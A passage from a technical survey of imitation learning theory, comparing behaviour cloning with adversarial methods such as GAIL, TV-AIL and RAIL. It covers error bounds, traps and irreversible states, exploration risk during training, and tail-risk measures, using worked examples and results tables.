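Without this condition, the result can fail even though the trap is just as bad. In the two-step example, suppose the expert's action in B leads to a third good state, C. Neither demonstration contains C or the trap, and half of the learner's probability ends up in one or the other. The total loss is 2 for every β, so minimizing it doesn't teach the learner to avoid the trap.

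Under the full set of assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy with the lowest possible loss takes the expert's action in all good states at every step except the last. Nothing follows the last step, so ties there can remain. If both demonstrations had ended in A, for example, the loss would be the same whatever the learner did in B at step 2. A wrong action at that point forfeits only one reward, so the imitation gap is at most 1 however long the episode. Up to a constant factor, the bound is

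imitation gap ≤ min{ 1, √(|S| / N) }

where |S| is the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. The horizon doesn't appear in it. Using the cloned policy for the last step alone would improve the second term to |S|/N.

### One demonstration and a thousand steps

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on a problem with 19 equally likely good states, one trap and two actions. The expert's total reward equals the number of steps. The table shows imitation gaps averaged over 20 runs.

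| Steps | Demonstrations | Cloning | TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 98.89 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 998.87 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1,998.88 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 997.60 | 0.55 |

Cloning fails almost immediately. One demonstration shows the expert's action in only one of the 19 good states at each step, and the cloned policy picks one of two actions at random in the other 18. It avoids the trap with probability 1/19 + ½ × 18/19, or about 0.53 per step, so it collects a little over one reward on average before it falls in.

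GAIL behaved similarly to TV-AIL, with a gap of 0.95 at 1,000 steps. A learner that chose wrongly only at the last step, in all 18 states that the demonstration missed there, would lose 18/19, or about 0.95. These learners stored a separate choice for every state and step, so a neural network's ability to generalise between similar states can't explain their success.

The pattern was similar on Hopper. These figures are averages of five runs with one demonstration, and a negative gap means the learner scored higher than the expert.

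| Steps | Expert's total reward | Gap, cloning | Gap, TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 |

Cloning earned about 1 per cent less reward than the expert over 100 steps and 96 per cent less over 2,000. TV-AIL's reward stayed close to the expert's throughout. At 100 steps cloning was closer to the expert than TV-AIL was, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

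The Hopper results are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely, because the learner did not know the transition probabilities, it used neural networks, and a wrong movement on Hopper doesn't always cause a fall. Xu and colleagues note that network design and other practical choices affect results on such tasks, and that a theory for neural networks would need further assumptions.

### When the match is only approximate

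Training rarely finds the policy with the lowest loss. If the learner's loss is within ε of the minimum, the bound on the imitation gap rises by 8ε/c. After the learner takes the expert's action in a good state, it has some probability of being in each good state at each later step. The constant c is the smallest of these probabilities across all the good states in which it could have taken that action. With 19 good states, c is at most 1/19, so the bound rises by at least 152ε.

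The incentive to avoid the trap shows why c matters. With one demonstration in the 19-state problem, only 1/19 of the probability diverted by a mistake would otherwise have gone to the recorded state. Making a mistake with probability δ at one step therefore adds only 2δ/19 to the loss at each later step. The total is about 105δ for the first of 1,000 steps but only about 0.1δ for the next-to-last, so a nearly optimal policy could still choose wrongly there quite often. Late mistakes lose little reward in this problem, but a robot's fall can do harm even on the next-to-last step.

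In the experiments, ε/c was about 0.44 at 1,000 steps. That makes the extra term about 3.5, which is small compared with the expert's total of 1,000. But c depends on the policy that training produces, so nobody can calculate it in advance. Xu and colleagues also don't explain why their training method produced policies with small ε and relatively large c.

### What the general bounds miss

Earlier guarantees were much weaker because they had to cover every possible problem. For cloning a deterministic expert, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* bounds the expected gap by |S|H²/N, up to a constant, and shows that no learner with only the demonstrations can improve on this rate in the worst case. The hard problem used to prove this limit also has a trap. All but one of its good states are rare, each occurring with probability 1/(N + 1) at each step, so each rare state has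 about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from all N demonstrations at a given step. With 20 states, two actions and 10,000 demonstrations, a cloned policy that guesses in missing states would lose about 1.7 over 100 steps and 6.5 over 200.

The same limit applies to a learner that can query the expert during N episodes, as DAgger does. Queries in common states don't reveal what to do in a rare state that the learner never reached. Yet Xu and colleagues note that this hard problem belongs to their class, so TV-AIL's gap on it is at most 1. Unlike the other learners, TV-AIL has the advantage of knowing where every action leads.

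Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared cloning with GAIL for discounted rewards. For cloning, their bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², the square of the effective horizon, and they show that some problems reach this rate. For GAIL and similar methods, it grows only with 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures divided by 1 − γ. For the cloned policy on the ledge, that distance is 0.30 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 3.0, close to the actual gap of 2.7.

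They caution that this comparison doesn't make GAIL better overall. The cloning bound assumes a small error in the actions, while the GAIL bound assumes a small divergence between occupancy measures, which may be harder to achieve. The GAIL bound also refers to the expert's true occupancy measure, but the learner has only an estimate of it from recordings.

A standard argument, which goes back to the early work on apprenticeship learning, accounts for this estimate in three steps:

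1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the imitation gap is at most the distance between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's, where distance means the sum of absolute differences over all steps.
2. That distance is at most the distance from the learner to the data plus the distance from the data to the expert.
3. The learner minimises its distance to the data, and the expert's own policy was one of the options. The learner is therefore at least as close to the data as the expert is.

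The gap is thus at most twice the estimation error, which is the distance between the data and the expert's true occupancy measure. This error scales roughly as H√(|S|/N), so the bound is linear in the horizon H.

The argument is correct but can be extremely loose. In the 1,000-step trap problem with one demonstration, the estimation error is 1,895, so the argument only guarantees a gap below about 3,790. No policy could lose more than 1,000, and TV-AIL lost 0.71. The guarantee is loose because every mismatch counts as a possible loss of reward, but nearly all the mismatch here is in which good state the learner is in, and every good state is worth the same.

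### When actions have no later effect

TV-AIL's advantage disappears if actions don't affect which states come next. In a second class of problems from Xu and colleagues, every state is absorbing, so the learner stays where it starts. At each step, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns 0. A wrong action loses reward only at that step, so the problem splits into H separate one-step problems.

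They tested this class with 100 states and 100 demonstrations. Over 1,000 steps, the average gap was 180 for TV-AIL and 184 for GAIL, and both roughly doubled over 2,000 steps. These matching methods performed similarly to how cloning would have. About 37 per cent of the states are missing from a dataset of this size, so a cloning learner that copied the expert in recorded states and chose by coin toss elsewhere would have a gap of about 183 over 1,000 steps.

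TV-AIL can choose wrongly even in a state that the recordings contain. In an example with one step and two equally likely states, four of ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. The learner is in the first state with probability 0.5, but only 0.4 of the data is there, all of it with the expert's action. The extra 0.1 of probability adds 0.1 to the loss whichever action the learner takes. The total loss is therefore 0.2 whether the learner always takes the expert's action or takes it only 80 per cent of the time in the first state and always in the second. The second policy has an imitation gap of 0.1. A cloned policy would have a gap of zero, because the data includes the expert's action in both states.

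This tie occurs under total variation but not under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.010 for always taking the expert's action and 0.074 for taking it 80 per cent of the time. GAIL's objective therefore favours the right policy. In a state with no recordings, the two actions still tie under both measures.

Over longer episodes, either objective can favour an action that contradicts the recordings. Suppose a driver always takes the main road at a junction. Half the time the road is clear, and half the time the driver is stuck in a jam for the rest of the trip. All three recorded trips happen to be clear, a one-in-eight chance. A side road, which the driver never uses, always leads to clear traffic. Taking the side road adds 2 to TV-AIL's loss at the junction but matches the data perfectly afterwards. Taking the main road matches the data at the junction but adds 1 at every later step.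 If ten steps follow, the loss is 2 for the side road and 10 for the main road. The corresponding Jensen-Shannon values are 1.4 and 4.3.

The learner would therefore leave the recorded route to reproduce results the driver got by luck, whatever the driver's reason for avoiding the side road. Ho and Ermon warned about matching recordings too exactly because of actions missing from the data. Here the driver takes the right action in every recording, and the objective still favours a different one.

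*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* describes the same weakness in general terms and proposes an algorithm, MIMIC-MD, that avoids it. MIMIC-MD splits the demonstrations in two. It copies the expert exactly in every state that the first half contains, so at the junction it would always take the main road. From the second half, it estimates how often the expert's episodes pass through a state missing from the first half and what happens in those episodes afterwards, and it matches only those parts.

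If the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert is deterministic, MIMIC-MD's gap is at most |S|H^{3/2}/N, up to a constant. With 20 states and 1,000 steps, and ignoring constants, reducing the bound to 1 would take about 630,000 demonstrations, compared with 20 million for cloning. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that the algorithm can run efficiently. They also proved that with three or more states, no learner can keep its worst-case gap below the order of H^{3/2}/N, even if it knows the transitions. A guarantee that doesn't depend on the horizon therefore has to come from special features of the problem, such as every wrong action leading to a trap.

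### Unrecorded is not the same as dangerous

The trap in these problems is dangerous and absent from the data, but only its absence affects the learner, because TV-AIL's loss depends on occupancies and not on rewards. The trap in the two-step example could instead be a lay-by where a car can stop safely, with a reward of 1 for pulling in and 1 for staying there. With the same transitions and demonstrations, the loss would still be 2 − β, and the learner would still avoid the lay-by completely.

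The performance guarantee still holds, because the learner earns as much as the expert. Avoiding the lay-by is merely unnecessary, but if stopping there were safer than driving on from B, a learner that always drove on would still have the lowest loss. Xu and colleagues also attribute the avoidance of bad states to the expert never visiting them.

When every action leads to states missing from the data, the loss can't distinguish safe actions from fatal ones, for the same reason it can't in the obstacle example, where all the recordings are on one side.

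When demonstrations include dangerous behavior, the learner is trained to reproduce it, as when Abbeel and Ng's learner copied a driver who tried to hit other cars. If the expert took the wrong action in the second demonstration and ended up in the trap, a learner would minimize the loss by also falling in half the time.

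## Training by trial and error: entering unvisited states before learning is finished

TV-AIL can compute that a wrong action leads to the trap because it has the transition probabilities. A learner without them has to find this out by acting, so it may fall into the trap several times before it learns to avoid it.

GAIL starts from a policy network with random weights. Ho and Ermon write that it "explores randomly" to find the actions that bring its occupancy measure closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can ask the expert for those actions. On the ledge, a policy that chose between the two actions by coin toss would fall in about 13 per cent of ten-step episodes. GAIL itself does nothing to make early episodes safer than this, so a separate safety layer would have to override the policy's actions.

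### A bonus for uncertainty

A proof that a learner will end up close to the expert must rule out the possibility that the learner never tried the right actions. Algorithms with such proofs therefore push the learner towards actions whose results are still uncertain. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with an explicit bonus in its algorithm, Dually Regularized AIL.

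The algorithm has two regularisers. One subtracts τ times the KL divergence between the learner's action probabilities and those of a fixed reference policy. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, this is the entropy term from GAIL, up to a constant. The other restrains the learned reward r, which lies between −1 and 1, by subtracting

(α/2) · Σₕ ( ω · E_E[r²] + (1 − ω) · E_π[r²] )

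from the objective that the reward maximises. The strength of the penalty is α, and ω divides it between the expert's state-action pairs and the learner's. For a pair that the expert visits with probability p and the learner with probability q, the best reward with ω = 1/2 is 2(p − q) / (α(p + q)), cut off at −1 and 1. Outside the expert's support this equals −2/α, or −1 if α is below 2, so the penalty for leaving the support is always finite. Where neither goes, the reward is again undetermined.

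Each round of training consists of one episode and the calculations around it:

1. Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm estimates the future reward of each action from all earlier episodes, using the current learned reward.
2. It adds a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is largest for actions unlike any the learner has tried, and shrinks as similar experience accumulates.
3. It sets the probability of each action in proportion to π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where π_ref is the reference policy and Q is the estimate including the bonus.
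4. It runs this policy for one episode.
5. It raises the learned reward on the demonstrated pairs and lowers it on the pairs from the new episode, making smaller changes where it already has a lot of data.

After K episodes, the algorithm returns a mixture of all K training policies. At the start of each later episode, it picks one of these policies at random.

The bonus can be very large. Suppose the robot on the ledge trains for 1,000 episodes of ten steps, and the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state, action and step. With the bonus from the proof, set for a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, walking straight ahead at the edge keeps the highest possible estimate for at least the first 200 tries at any given step. Until then, the estimates give the learner no reason to prefer stepping inward, even if every try ends in a fall. An engineer would probably use a smaller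 bonus, but any bonus of this kind rewards the learner for entering states it knows little about, and at the start of training these include the fatal ones.

The reference policy offers some protection, because the learner never takes an action to which π_ref gives probability zero. Someone who already knew that the step was fatal could exclude it this way. Zhou and colleagues mention a cloned policy as a possible reference, but it would not exclude the step if the recordings didn't include the edge.

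Zhou and colleagues prove that, for fixed α, τ and ω, a regularised gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for problems of this generality shrank in proportion to 1/√K + 1/√N, so making the gap ten times smaller required a hundred times as much data, rather than about ten times as much. However, the regularised gap differs from the ordinary imitation gap because it includes the two penalties, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the fast rates do not carry over directly to the ordinary gap.

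### From the imitation gap to visits

A bound on the ordinary imitation gap can also limit visits to dangerous states. Many of these bounds hold for every reward in some class at once. Let B be a set of states, such as the ground below the ledge, and take the reward that is −1 for each step spent in B and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected total reward is then minus its expected number of visits to B. If the class contains this reward and the gap is at most ε, then

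E_π[visits to B] − E_E[visits to B] ≤ ε

On average, the learner therefore visits B at most ε more times per episode than the expert does, or at most ε times if the expert never enters B.

The number of extra visits that a gap in reward allows depends on how the reward is scaled. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) assumes that the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and 1. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a penalty on every visit can be at most 1/1,000, so a gap of 0.01 allows ten extra visits per episode.

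If the penalty isn't in the class, the bound doesn't limit visits to B. Suppose every reward in the class depends only on a car's speed. A learner that drove at the expert's speeds but hit pedestrians would have a gap of zero. Feature matching fails in the same way when a hazard is missing from the list of features.

In the proofs, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rewards in the class. The natural logarithm is 4.6 for a class with one penalty for each of 100 listed hazards, and 693 for a class with a penalty for every subset of 1,000 states. The short list needs far fewer demonstrations, but somebody has to know the hazards to write it.

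The bound applies to the policy that the algorithm returns and does not limit any particular training episode. For Dually Regularized AIL and several similar algorithms, the returned policy is drawn at random from the training policies, so its average number of excess visits is also the average over training. The total over K episodes can therefore be as large as Kε. If ε is 1/√K, then after 10,000 episodes the returned policy makes at most 0.01 excess visits per episode on average, but training can include up to 100. With a million episodes, the limits are 0.001 per episode for the returned policy and 1,000 during training. All of these visits could happen early in training. The guarantee also does not apply if an engineer deploys only the last policy instead of drawing one at random.

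For Dually Regularized AIL, the calculation needs a correction. Suppose the expert never enters B, α is 1 and ω is 1/2. Rearranging the regularised gap, now written ε, gives

average visits to B ≤ (ε + τ · KL_E) / 0.75

where KL_E is the expert's KL divergence from the reference policy, added up over the episode. For an expert who always picks one of two actions, a uniform reference and 100 steps, KL_E is 69. With τ = 0.01, the bound still allows 0.92 visits per episode when ε is zero, and more data cannot reduce it. Lowering τ shrinks this term but enlarges the part of ε that depends on practice, which is proportional to 1/(τK). The two balance when τ is proportional to 1/√K, and the bound then falls with the square root of K again.

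### Hopeful estimates and learned models

An earlier algorithm, OPT-AIL, has a guarantee for the ordinary gap (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*). It fits estimates of future reward to past episodes, but subtracts from the fitting error a multiple of the highest estimate for the initial state. It therefore selects the most optimistic of the estimates that fit the data about equally well, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. This encourages exploration without a separate bonus for every state, which would be hard to compute for a neural network. The numbers of demonstrations and practice episodes both grow with 1/ε², and the guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the reward class.

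A practical version of OPT-AIL was tested on eight simulated control tasks, with 500,000 steps of practice and five runs per task. That is far less practice than GAIL had in 2016, although the tasks differ. With a single demonstration, OPT-AIL was the only method that came close to the expert on Finger Spin, Walker Run and Hopper Hop.

A learner can also practise in a model of the environment, where a fall wastes only computing time. Li and colleagues do this in MB-AIL, which learns the transition probabilities from real episodes and uses those probabilities to plan. They gave each method 64 demonstrations and averaged total rewards over three runs. The last two columns show approximately how many real steps each method needed to reach its best performance.

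| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

MB-AIL needed between a quarter and a half as many real steps as OPT-AIL. On Humanoid the step counts aren't comparable, because OPT-AIL levelled off at about a third of the expert's reward. Neither set of experiments reports falls, so fewer steps are only indirect evidence of fewer accidents.

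The model needs examples of falls to learn about them, and the version of MB-AIL with a proof is also optimistic. It keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, then chooses the policy and model that together give the highest predicted reward. One real fall rules out any model in which walking off the edge is always safe. But suppose the robot always falls in one candidate model and falls half the time in another. With 1,000 episodes and a 5 per cent chance that the proof's guarantee fails, the proof's threshold would keep the second model until the robot had fallen 108 times.

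The proof also shows when little practice is needed. The main terms in Li and colleagues' bounds scale with the variance of the total reward, so they shrink as the environment and the policies become more predictable. Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on practice, using a problem in which the first action can lead to an absorbing state with no reward. Every algorithm needs a number of practice episodes on this problem that grows with 1/ε², but that number falls exponentially as demonstrations are added, and with enough demonstrations the lower limit disappears.

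### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy, instead of random weights, would greatly reduce the trial and error GAIL needs. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), Xu, Chen and colleagues cite four later studies in which it helped little, because the cloned policy typically got worse early in adversarial training. They attribute this decline to the learned reward, which is still random when training begins and so can make a good policy worse.

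Their algorithm, CoPT-AIL, starts the reward at log π_BC(a | s), the logarithm of the cloned policy's action probabilities. The justification assumes an expert who takes every action with some probability and takes better actions exponentially more often. For such an expert,

log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

where r is the true reward, s′ is the next state and V measures how much the expert can expect from a state onwards. Added up over an episode, the V terms cancel except for the one at the initial state, which is the same for every policy. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same under log π_E as under the true reward.

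This works surprisingly well on the ledge. If the recording contains no slip, the log-probability is 0 for going straight in the middle and −0.69 for either action at the edge or on the ground. A fall lowers the reward by 0.69 at every later step, so the initial reward discourages falling even though no recording contains the edge. This depends on the clone giving both actions similar probabilities in unfamiliar states. If a neural network gave one action on the ground a probability of 99 per cent, that action's reward would be −0.01, and lying on the ground would be almost as good as walking.

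The guarantee has a similar weakness. It includes a term proportional to C/(KN), where C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the cloned policy's probability of being in a state to the expert's probability of being in it. If the expert fell in one episode in a million and the clone fell in 32 per cent of episodes, C would be at least 320,000. If the expert never fell, C would be infinite.

In tests on eight tasks with three runs each, learning was about as fast with only the policy cloned as with no pretraining, and training was unstable on two tasks. Starting both the policy and the reward from the clone made learning faster and steadier. However, cloning does not necessarily make the starting policy safer. In ten-step episodes on the ledge, the cloned policy's actual rate of falls is 32 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a random policy. The random policy falls less often because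 it spends much of its time in the recess, while the clone walks along the ledge like the expert until it reaches the edge, where it guesses which action to take.

### Learning from old data

An offline learner avoids new accidents during training because it can't run its own policy in the environment. It learns from the demonstrations and an additional set of recordings made earlier by other policies. In *Provably Efficient Adversarial Policy Imitation with Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues develop one version of GAIL that practises in the environment and another that learns offline. The offline version can't update its reward on episodes from its current policy, and its performance depends on how much of the expert's behaviour the additional data cover.

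Data that cover the expert's behavior may not include the hazards. On the ledge, they would include the edge and the step inward, but might not include a fall. A learner with no record of what happens when it walks straight on needs some rule for unrecorded actions. Assuming that these actions turn out well would be reckless, because there is no later episode to correct the mistake. The dead state of Syed and Schapire is the cautious alternative, but it also forbids the recess. If the extra recordings do include falls, another robot or person has already had those accidents.

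### Whether practice is necessary

Cloning involves no practice, and the case against it rests largely on compounding error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this case is weaker than it looks. They analyse cloning that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is how most people train cloned policies anyway. For a deterministic expert and a set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's own, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

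D_H² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / N

where D_H is the Hellinger distance, another measure of difference between distributions. It compares whole episodes, not single actions, and the horizon doesn't appear on the right. For a deterministic expert, D_H² is at least the probability that the learner departs from the expert's actions at any point in an episode. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner would depart from the expert in at most 2 per cent of episodes, however long they were.

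This doesn't contradict the quadratic bounds for cloning. The bounds for small numbers of states cover policies that can make a separate choice at every step, so log |Π| grows with the horizon. If the same policy is used at every step, log |Π| stays fixed, and longer demonstrations also contain more examples.

The table, based on a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, shows how the data requirements grow as the target gap ε shrinks.

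| Method | Gap | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | ordinary | 1/ε | none |
| Cloning, any expert | ordinary | 1/ε² | none |
| OPT-AIL | ordinary | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| MB-AIL | ordinary | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Dually Regularized AIL | regularised | 1/ε | 1/ε |

Zhou and colleagues accept that the success of cloning shows that practice is not always necessary. Li and colleagues add that cloning can need fewer demonstrations than matching when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random. A cloning learner only has to copy actions, but a matching learner has to estimate how often each state occurs, and chance affects the frequencies in the demonstrations, as with the driver whose three recorded trips all had clear roads. Matching has the advantage when the class of rewards is much simpler than the class of policies. In the extreme case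 of a single known reward, it needs no demonstrations.

The main reply to Foster and colleagues is that their bound doesn't apply under misspecification, when no policy available to the learner equals the expert's. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert with probability 0.001 at each step, it will depart from the expert at least once in 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes, and more demonstrations won't help. Bagnell's linear steering model was probably such a case. Practice helps because the learner can favour errors it can recover from, which *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* describes as the advantage of interactive methods.

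Practice doesn't remove the problem, though. MB-AIL's reward on Walker fell from 4,170 to 705 when Li and colleagues cut its policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256. Halving the reward network's units barely mattered. They take this as evidence that rewards are simpler to represent than policies, but it also shows that interaction did not make up for a policy network that was too small. The guarantees for adversarial methods also assume realisability. OPT-AIL's guarantee requires the true reward to be in its reward class, and MB-AIL's also requires the true transition probabilities to be among its candidate models. If every candidate model understates the danger at the edge, planning with the best of them can send the real robot over it.

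## Rare and irreversible events: from time spent in a state to the chance of reaching it

A bound on expected visits to a dangerous state is useful if each visit does about the same harm. If the first visit does all the harm, the bound needs to be on the probability that the learner ever reaches the state, which can be high even when the state's occupancy is tiny.

Suppose the learner spends an average share δ of an episode's H steps in a set B of bad states. That is an average of Hδ steps per episode, so its probability of entering B at least once is at most Hδ. The probability equals Hδ if no episode contains more than one step in B. With H = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, Hδ is 1, so the learner could enter B in every episode. For the same H, δ alone guarantees a probability below 1 per cent only if it is below 0.00001.

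A permanent fall counts for more than a brief visit unless it happens late, when discounting gives it very little weight. A certain and permanent fall at step t has occupancy γᵗ, which is about 0.0066 for γ = 0.99 and t = 500. If the learner copies the expert perfectly until then, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert is at most 0.0091. In the obstacle example, a driver who never crashed but went left 60 per cent of the time had a divergence of 0.0101. The learner that is certain to fall would therefore score better under GAIL's objective than the driver who never crashed.

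The robot on the ledge shows the same effect. Suppose it makes only one mistake, which is to walk off the edge once in every hundred visits to it. With γ = 0.9, it spends 0.7 per cent of its discounted time on the ground, but it falls in 60 per cent of walks of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.999, it would spend 48 per cent of its discounted time on the ground, which would show up in any divergence.

### The worst tenth of episodes

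Average rewards can also hide rare failures. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) used the task's true reward to calculate episode costs, then compared the full distribution of those costs for 250 episodes from GAIL and 250 from the expert on Hopper and on Humanoid. Very bad episodes were more common under GAIL.

They measured this with two quantities from finance. The value at risk (VaR) at 90 per cent is the smallest cost that at least 90 per cent of episodes stay within. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst 10 per cent. Suppose one robot has a cost of 1 in 95 episodes out of 100 and 20 in the other five, while a second robot has a cost of 1.95 every time. Their average costs are equal. VaR is lower for the first robot, at 1 against 1.95, because it doesn't reflect how bad the worst episodes are. CVaR is 10.5 for the first robot (five episodes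 at 20 and five at 1) and 1.95 for the second.

For a cost Z and a tail consisting of the worst share q of episodes, CVaR is

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of: ν + (1/q) · E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ]

and the ν that gives the minimum is the VaR. Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL) adds this expression to GAIL's objective:

min over π and ν, max over D of: E_π[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)] − H(π) + κ · { ν + (1/q) · E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] }

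The learner doesn't know the true cost during training, so Z here is the discounted total of costs computed from the discriminator's output over one episode. Only episodes with a total above ν contribute to the expectation in the last term, so the extra penalty on the policy comes from the episodes the discriminator rates worst. Santara and colleagues set q to 0.1 and chose κ, the weight, separately for each task, between 0.25 and 0.75, after a rough search.

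The table shows their results converted back into rewards. The first three columns of figures give the reward that 90 per cent of episodes reach, and the last three give the average reward over the worst 10 per cent of episodes.

| Task | Expert, 90% reach | GAIL | RAIL | Expert, worst tenth | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −5.9 | −9.6 | −7.3 | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 3,755 | 1,758 | 3,746 | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
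| HalfCheetah | 3,432 | 2,688 | 3,150 | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 5,403 | 5,314 | 5,404 | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 9,840 | 2,641 | 9,252 | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL did better than GAIL on every task by both measures, and its worst episodes were better than the expert's on three tasks. GAIL's worst episodes were worse than the expert's on four tasks but clearly better on Walker. On Reacher, GAIL's costs had no heavy tail, but RAIL still helped. Santara and colleagues explain that if costs follow a bell curve, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so lowering CVaR also improves ordinary episodes.

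These figures come from 50 episodes per policy, so each "worst tenth" is an average over about five episodes, and they include no measure of variation between training runs. The Humanoid result for GAIL is also hard to reconcile with Ho and Ermon's earlier policy, which averaged 10,362 with the same number of demonstrations. A policy with that average and a worst-tenth average of 1,299 would need to average almost 11,400 in its other episodes, far above the expert's average. The GAIL policy in this comparison was probably worse than theirs overall, not only in its worst episodes.

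### Comparing tails with tails

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor results. This didn't surprise them, because the policy is the only source of randomness in the standard simulated tasks. They also thought one of the gradients in the RAIL paper was wrong, since it was a single number, and corrected it in their own version of RAIL.

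Their main objection concerns what RAIL compares. It sets the learner's worst episodes against the expert's average ones. If bad luck ruins a tenth of everyone's episodes, then even a perfect copy of the expert shows a mismatch. Their own method, RS-GAIL, compares averages with averages and tails with tails. For a candidate cost function f, the mismatch is

E[C_π] − E[C_E] + λ · ( CVaR[C_π] − CVaR[C_E] )

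where C_π and C_E are the learner's and the expert's episode costs under f. The adversary looks for the f that makes this as large as possible, again with a regulariser. The aim is a learner whose expected cost is as low as possible and whose CVaR is no higher than the expert's.

Lacotte and colleagues also prove that matching occupancy measures can't achieve this. If the Wasserstein distance between the two occupancy measures is at most δ, the learner's CVaR can exceed the expert's by δ/q, because a small average difference may come entirely from the tail. If a learner's cost is 100 higher than the expert's in one episode out of a hundred and equal in the rest, its average cost is only 1 higher, but its CVaR for the worst 1 per cent is 100 higher.

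They added noise to four tasks to introduce risk, then trained each method with 100 demonstrations and ten random seeds. The table shows the average reward in the worst 30 per cent of episodes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
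| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

RAIL still does better than GAIL on three tasks, although the intervals separate them only on Walker, and GAIL does better on Pendulum. RS-GAIL had the best tail results on every task, but it was clearly ahead of RAIL only on CartPole. Its lead became statistically significant when Lacotte and colleagues averaged over the ten best of each run's last 100 policies. This test is generous because picking the best policies requires the true costs, which an imitator doesn't have. On Hopper and Walker, they added noise to the costs and not to the robot's movements, so a bad episode there doesn't necessarily involve a fall.

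Neither method helps much with very rare events. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes has at most ten times as much weight in the CVaR of the worst tenth of episodes as in the average. It would also be missing from 99 per cent of the 100-episode batches that Lacotte and colleagues trained on. Santara and colleagues point out that RAIL lowers the risk only after training is over.

### Two drugs on alternate days

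An occupancy measure also leaves out the order of events. Suppose a doctor treats a patient with two drugs, A and B. The doctor tosses a coin to pick the first drug and alternates daily after that, because either drug is poisonous if taken two days in a row. The recorded state is the same every day, so this is a problem with one state and two actions.

The doctor's occupancy measure is 0.5 for each drug. A learner without memory that chooses by coin toss each day has the same occupancy measure, both overall and on each day, so TV-AIL's step-by-step comparison would also show no difference. Yet this learner repeats a drug within the first two days half the time and within ten days 99.8 per cent of the time, while the doctor never repeats one. Ho and Ermon's claim that only one policy has a given occupancy measure applies to policies without memory, but the doctor's policy uses memory.

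Adding yesterday's drug to the state would solve the problem, because taking A after A would then be outside the expert's support and a discriminator could learn to penalise it. This requires knowing that yesterday's drug matters. The safest choice would be to put the entire history into the state, but then no state would occur twice, and counting visits would be useless.

### Asking when the models disagree

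Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, do work with entire histories. Their learner acts in a single unbroken run, with no episodes and no resets even for training, like a driver who has only one car. It starts with a list of candidate models of the expert, each of which gives the probability of every action after every possible history. Each model has a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The learner then repeats these steps:

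1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A model gains weight if it gave a high probability to the actions the expert has chosen so far. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
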